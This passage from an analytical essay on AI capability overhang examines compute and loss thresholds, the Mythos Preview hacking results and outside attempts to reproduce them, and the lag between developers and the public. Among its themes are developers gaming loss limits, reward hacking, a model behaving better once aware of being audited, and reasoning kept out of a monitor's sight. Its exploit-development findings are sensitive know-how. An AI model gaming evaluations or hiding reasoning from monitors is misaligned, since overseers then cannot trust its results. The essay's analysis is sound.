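Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is another problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists it among the methods that can produce large gains but that regulatory frameworks often leave out. The EU total includes the compute for generating synthetic data, but it isn't obvious that it should also include the compute used to train the model that generated the data. If it doesn't, a small model can gain much of a large model's ability with little recorded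 compute.

The gap is wider for a company that improves someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally becomes responsible as a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the techniques with large compute-equivalent gains use around 1% of that amount or less.

Even among one company's flagship models, the one trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model, partly because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have given closer attention to the weaker one.

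Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then clearly raise the total. This reasoning was sensible, but Epoch AI overlooked how quickly the rest of the training process would improve.

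In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese outlet's account of the company's disclosures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

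SB 53 still partly covers such a company. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, and its framework duties continue even if its next model falls below. However, the duty to publish a report at release depends on whether the model being released is above the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵, which would help for a while before the same problem recurred.

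Unlike any test of ability, a compute threshold can flag a model before it exists, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. This makes compute thresholds a reasonable way to decide which developers should be testing their models carefully, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a particular model is safe.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

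In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. He therefore proposes that developers report how well their base models predict text and use that figure in shared safety limits.

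Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to the fourth. After doing this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

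OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*) to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means the typical probability the model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

Most of that fall is recent. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

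Capability indexes show no matching break. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use loss as a stand-in for ability, and there are several explanations for it:

- **Delayed work arriving together.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it already had, an overhang in the hardware sense. The fast decline would then be a period of catching up.
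- **Better use of long answers.** Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that benchmark scores depend on two things, the strength of the base model and how well the model uses many tokens of output. If the second drove progress before 2026 and the first drove more of it afterwards, total ability could have grown steadily while loss changed pace.
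- **A flaw in the measurement.** Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. OpenAI's sample is small, and recent models have had more training on code.

METR also found that Anthropic's loss declined faster in 2026, though the acceleration was less pronounced than OpenAI's. This makes it somewhat less likely that a flaw specific to OpenAI's sample is the whole explanation.

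### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, alongside scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, called AECI. These are some of them, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
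| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses are measured on different texts, so they can't be compared with each other. The index scores aren't quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones. The useful comparisons are between models from the same company.

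Loss showed almost none of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. It fell by 0.002, about five weeks of decline at the slow rate before 2026, while the index rose by 22 points. Epoch AI's long-run trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so if the two indexes have similar scales, 22 points is about 16 months of ordinary progress.

A fixed limit on loss can rule out one model while allowing another that scores higher. If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's text, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The relation between loss and scores has remained uneven among recent models. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each scored almost five points higher than the model before, but loss fell more than five times as much with Fable 5.2 as with Fable 5.1.

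Kaplan's first objection to using loss as a limit is that loss doesn't measure what large-scale reinforcement learning adds. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, later models gained 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had not changed.

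A limit on loss might therefore halve the pace of progress at best, and it would become weaker each year. If a company stayed at a limit for two years, its models could still gain about 14 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Whoever set the limit would have to keep tightening it to hold the danger constant. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and a real cap would probably make the problem worse, because companies would move their effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. In support of Pachocki's case, measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference to the result, so the choice of OpenAI's own code may not matter much.

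Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some of the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Faking a low score on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

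How serious this is depends on who does the measuring. An outside evaluator with access to the training code would probably notice a strange objective added in the last week of training. Legitimate design choices would be harder to police, since a company might make a change partly to avoid the limit and partly for another good reason.

The third objection is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more intensive reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and may even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe, because Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67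 for Fable 5.2.

That is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from four models at one company. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the auditors. Another risk is that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan responds that the monitoring models improve too. The first objection is by far the strongest of the three, and it would hold even if every company reported its loss honestly.

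Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning. Most usefully for the problem of overhang, it can reveal an improvement in the base model before anyone has learned to use that improvement. A sharp fall in loss with ordinary test scores could mean that the new model has capabilities that its testers haven't yet elicited, and that they should test it again after each round of post-training. The fall at OpenAI in 2026 may be such a case, or it may be the catching up that gw describes. The loss figures alone aren't enough to tell which, but a developer that waited for benchmark scores to change before investigating would lose the early warning that loss can provide.

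## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability and the attempts to reproduce it with older models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model was so capable at hacking. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had been released two months earlier and could barely do some of the same work. Within weeks, however, security companies reported that Opus 4.6 and far cheaper models could find several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the new model. If older models already had the same hacking ability, this was a capability overhang discovered late. Otherwise, better testing of those models would have given no warning of what Mythos Preview could do.

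The answer differs between vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack, such as one that lets an outsider run their own code on somebody else's machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs both skills, and that Anthropic claimed a leap in both.

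### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' ability to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

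In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each run could cause. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding faults, and much better at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most serious grade, where the attacker takes full control of the program, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten.

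Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to hack. To find flaws, they used the same simple scaffold as they had with earlier models. It ran Claude Code on an isolated copy of the software with a short request to look for a vulnerability. A better scaffold therefore can't explain the improvement.

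Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The company wanted defenders to fix the most important software before models like this became widely available, so it limited access to partners in Project Glasswing and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It may also have had a commercial reason. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

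Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic couldn't describe them. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic didn't disclose how often the model had flagged sound code as flawed.

### What independent testers measured

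The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model before the announcement. Its tests included a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A gain of less than 40% in average progress was thus enough to raise the number of completed attacks from zero to three, much as small gains per step produce sudden success on long chains of arithmetic.

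The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies. But the models were still making progress when they reached AISI's spending limit, so they could probably have done better with a larger budget.

AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received this newer version on 7 April. AISI's first report therefore understated the abilities of the model already in use, even though AISI had tested competently and before release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a big jump in capability doesn't always require a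 new model release.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, being seven months ahead of trend means that about nine months of ordinary progress, or 1.9 doublings, arrived in the two months between the models. One release would have used up nearly all of a two-doubling safety buffer. With Epoch AI's interval, the range is 1.1 to 3.2 doublings, and the conversion is rough because the index and AISI's task lengths measure different things.

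Two new benchmarks gave more detail. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. No other model did so on any of them with the same scaffold. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

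The evidence on discovery is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI warns that the increase could reflect a sharp rise in spending as much as a better model, since Anthropic was paying for much of the searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

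The curl project, which maintains a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, later found six more vulnerabilities in curl, so there had been more to find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and compared Mythos Preview with elite security researchers.

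### Looking for the same flaws with older models

AISLE was also among the first to try to reproduce Anthropic's results. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, chose two of Anthropic's showcase examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing each flaw and asked whether it was secure.

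All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, and another recovered part of it, while a model that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, meaning the software and expertise used to choose where to look and to check the results.

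*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a harder test of the models by Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The researchers picked the file, but the model divided it into parts, and a separate agent examined each part. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced a flaw in the video library FFmpeg or one in the security library wolfSSL.

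The results were much worse in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company. Semgrep gave five models a whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times for each flaw. None of the 80 attempts gave a complete and correct account as its main finding. The models did much better when given only the function, or short section of code, that contained the flaw.

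Fort later replied with a scanner, which the last row of this table covers:

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with context and hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully recovered by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, function | One function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each 8 of 8, in part | At least two of its three parts: Opus 4.6 8 of 8, GPT-5.4 6 of 8 |
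| Semgrep, file | One whole file | As main finding, in part: Opus 4.6 0 of 8, GPT-5.4 2 of 8 | As main finding: both 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model split into parts | Both 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 0 of 3 |
| Fort, scanner | One whole file, in several stages | 13 of 18 runs, across six models | None reported |

The most informative comparison is Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw. It failed all eight times Semgrep gave it the whole file with a plain request, but succeeded in all three of Vidoc's attempts, where the agent went through the file piece by piece. The two companies scored answers differently and ran few attempts, but this looks like a large elicitation gap in a model that was already public.

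### Why finding a known flaw proves less than it seems to

Recognising a flaw is much easier than searching for one. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Several models could identify all nine when someone pointed them straight at the bug and told them what to look for, but a real attacker doesn't know where to point them. FreeBSD's core code has roughly 35,000 files, and Vidoc's method cost up to $30 a file, so covering them all could cost about $1 million. A government could afford that, but most criminals could not, though a good way of ranking files would reduce the cost considerably.

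Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw made the task easier still by telling the models to consider the specific behaviour that causes it. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully independent search, but argues that a well-designed system would supply similar context on its own.

The most serious problem is false alarms. A reader pointed out that one of Fort's small models still reported a vulnerability in the patched FreeBSD code. Fort ran more tests and found that most of the models did the same, and three of them were wrong every time. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will catch every real flaw, but it is useless for deciding where to look.

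Even a modest error rate can make real flaws hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose five of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 200 is real, and someone has to check them all. The ability to write exploits helps, because a working attack shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

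### AISLE's reply

Fort answered the complaint about hand-picked code by building a simple scanner that gives every file in a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, searches for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. *System Over Model* reports that six models using this scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file that contained it. They correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18 runs, so the extra stages had removed most of the earlier false alarms on that code.

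Fort then ran the scanner on all of FreeBSD's core code, using OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Model use for all of the work, including tests on other models and another operating system, cost under $100.

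This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without being told where to look, but weaker evidence that they can match Mythos Preview. Fort didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and expected the scanner to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found.

An outside test supports both sides. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models small enough for a home computer. Both missed the flaw on the first run. In repeat tests on the relevant file, one found it in all 17 runs, and the other's finding passed review in 11 of 14. The first misses were bad luck, and a tester who stopped after that run would have badly underestimated both models. But one model's first run had also passed 30 findings as valid, and only one was a real defect. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach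 each flaw cut the 30 to five without changing the model.

None of these tests reproduced the exploits. Fort asked models how they might attack the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers, but nobody checked whether the attacks would work. Vidoc didn't attempt the full exploit. AISLE later pointed to three FreeBSD security advisories for flaws it had found, as many as Anthropic received in the same release cycle. But it said it wasn't claiming to match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

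### A new ability, a hidden one, or both

If latent capability itself rose sharply between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then the tests of Opus 4.6 were about right, and the assumption of gradual progress failed. Better elicitation of Opus 4.6 wouldn't have given more warning. A developer would have needed a buffer larger than the capability gain from one model to the next, smaller gains between models, or a thorough test of the new model before anyone used it.

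Exploit development fits this reading best. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome on 21 of 41 flaws, while rival models using the same scaffold reached it on none. That scaffold may not be the best one for older models, so poor elicitation could explain some of the difference. The only other model to reach the most serious outcome used a private scaffold and did so on just two flaws, which suggests that scaffolds help a little. But nobody has published a long, well-funded attempt to get full exploits out of Opus 4.6, so poor elicitation could still explain more of the difference than this result suggests.

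If older models already had the ability and a better scaffold could have brought it out, the assumption that tests can detect progress was wrong. In that case, the warning should have come months earlier, and restricting the new model protects people less than it seems to, because attackers already have the old ones. The problem would also be easier to fix, since a few companies needed only days or weeks to show what public models could do. The results on finding flaws fit this reading fairly well, at least for flaws like the one in FreeBSD.

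The best explanation is probably that older models already had a hidden ability to find flaws, while the ability to write exploits was mostly new. An attack needs both skills, so for someone who has neither, a model's hidden skill at finding flaws is harmless until a model can also write the exploit. The attacker can then use both at once, so the observed danger rises faster than either skill did, leaving less warning time.

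By contrast, an attacker who could already write exploits might have used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in February, without needing Mythos Preview. For that attacker, the April announcement would have come too late to be a warning. Anyone setting a threshold for "dangerous hacking ability" therefore needs to specify whom the model would be helping, because experts and novices may cross it months apart.

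### What outsiders could have known before April

AI's progress in finding software flaws was public. AISLE had been using AI to find them since mid-2025, including all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in one release of OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic. Opus 4.6 had reported 112 bugs to Firefox, and every one was real. Anyone following this work would have expected a better model to find many more.

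The improvement in exploiting flaws was harder to foresee. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true and would have reassured readers, but a month later it was no longer true of Anthropic's best model. The two successful Firefox exploits were an early sign that this could change quickly.

A benchmark with partial credit might have made this visible. ExploitBench scores 16 separate abilities that lead up to a full exploit, and Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was the first model to get any further than triggering the flaw. But ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview. If it had existed in February, outsiders would have had about two months of warning that models were starting to get past that point. That would have helped, though most of the world's software makers would need longer to prepare.

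Extrapolating from AISI's hacking tests would also have underestimated progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even that trend. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were a one-time break or the start of a faster trend. Both models succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that the tests could no longer measure their abilities well.

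### How quickly other models caught up

The lead over other companies was short by some measures. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. AISI later reported three of ten for GPT-5.5, but by then the stronger version of Mythos Preview had reached six. Much of the early argument that the two models were equal relied on comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks that both models had nearly solved.

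Models with downloadable parameters took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, since anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its parameters are public.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, found that the model completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32% with partial credit but produced no full exploits, while the strongest models averaged 20 full exploits out of 41. Opus 4.6 had also earned only partial credit, and the next release, Mythos Preview,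 produced 21 full exploits.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so for attacks on networks, defenders had about seven months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and a downloadable equivalent. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, and November is at the early end of that range. The tests covered network attacks, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

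GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, shows how much capability can remain hidden in published parameters. Z.ai released it in June, and AISI tested it for its July estimate without making any special effort to elicit its abilities. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. Every improvement came from post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test of known vulnerabilities, and came close to them on ExploitBench.

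CyberGym was nearly saturated by then, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its hacking index. But GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai's training may have taught the model some of this ability, rather than only drawing out what it already had. Either way, anyone able to do similar training could have started from GLM-5.2 in June, when the public test results showed weaker hacking ability.

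## What outsiders see: unused abilities, unreleased models and dated studies

Even when a developer elicits everything a model can do, the public may get no warning, because the developer knows about the ability and officials, researchers and users don't. If outsiders learn of it r months after the developer does, their worst-case warning is:

(b − g) × d − t − r

With a two-doubling buffer, a doubling time of 3.6 months, continuous testing and no hidden gap, a three-month reporting delay cuts outsiders' warning from 7.2 months to 4.2. With a hidden gap of 1.5 doublings, they hear more than a month too late. The delay affects people who have to prepare elsewhere, such as software makers with flaws to fix and legislators deciding whether they need a threshold rule at all, but not the safeguards that the developer builds itself.

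### Abilities that people pay for and don't use

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures overhang in the adoption sense, the gap between what models can do and how people use them every day. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, which it called "thinking capabilities". Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

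Power users also used almost three times as many per message, so they seem to send a little over twice as many messages and to ask for harder work in each. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber. Even among active users of the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning.

These figures measure effort, which is a rough guide to unused ability. Someone who gets a good answer from a short question isn't wasting the model's ability, and a power user may still be far from the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI calls the measure imperfect for the second reason, and thinks the true gap is larger, partly because the sample leaves out subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan.

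OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the finding. The study promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, and recommends deeper use of tools like OpenAI's. Osborne (2026), who heads the programme, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that some countries risk falling behind in ways that will be hard to reverse. OpenAI chose the measure behind the sevenfold figure and holds the data, though the figure may well be right.

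Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and has no model to sell, also writes about an overhang. He published an essay called "The Overhang" in the newsletter *One Useful Thing* in September 2026. Its subtitle, "Using your deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste, and agency", emphasizes what the user brings.

*AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* quotes a Wall Street Journal column describing what Mollick considered a good example of capability overhang. Users of Claude Code had found a way to make it produce finished programs without human intervention, and one of the people behind the method was an Australian goatherd. Here the users were doing the elicitation. Millions of people experimenting with a model can find abilities that a small testing team misses, so low use may also leave more of its abilities undiscovered.

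### Studies of models that are already out of date

Officials who don't use the best models themselves may rely on published research, much of which covers weaker ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that evaluated language models. They could compare the models tested in 12,668 of these papers with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

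At Epoch AI's long-run rate of progress, that is a delay of about eight months. At the pace of Anthropic's releases, it is closer to a year, since Claude Opus 4.5 came nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 7.9 points higher. METR's time horizons for those two models differ by 2.4 doublings. A reader who assumes the median paper describes the best AI could therefore be wrong by more than a two-doubling safety buffer, even before counting the time between the experiment and its publication.

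The 10.45 figure is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the other dates. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or roughly three to four months. The gap may be smaller in these papers because researchers who record dates take more care to test current models, or the estimated dates in the other papers may be too late, which would make those models look more outdated than they were.

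The gap grew by about four points a year. It could grow even if researchers weren't getting slower, because the same delay in months produces a larger gap when the best models improve faster.

Incomplete reporting of elicitation in these papers is a more serious problem, because readers can't correct for settings they don't know. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", and a doctor or official reasonably believes it.

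Small handicaps can add up. If each of nine choices about the model and its settings preserved 95% of performance, and the effects were independent, 63% would remain. At 90% each, 39% would remain. This is only an illustration, because real settings interact. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the studies with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change, and some failures found in an old model will still be there in a new one.

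One proposal is a 13-item reporting checklist, with funders providing access to models. This would help with future papers, but legislators would still be reading the existing ones for years.

### Models that only their developers can use

Even an up-to-date paper can usually cover only models its authors can access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside AI companies.

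In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Days later, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed measuring AI-led research, oversight and the use of computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

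The research measure tracks how much of the work of building AI is done by AI. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads, for instance by choosing the direction of research. The oversight measure covers how well people can monitor and intervene in what agents do on Anthropic's systems. The third measure shows how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify, which would matter if companies agreed to slow down.

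These measurements would complement capability tests, which estimate how close a model is to a threshold. Outsiders could take a rising share of AI-led research as a sign that the doubling time is about to get shorter. But a company reporting on itself can choose what to count, so Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

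According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

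METR's conclusion that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace rests partly on Anthropic's AECI scores. Since October 2025, these have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

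METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who sees only public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which Mowshowitz thinks rules out a single jump. That seems too strong, because the confidence interval is much wider than the change. Still, outsiders lacked the data most useful for telling a one-time jump from a lasting increase in speed.

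### What METR could and couldn't publish

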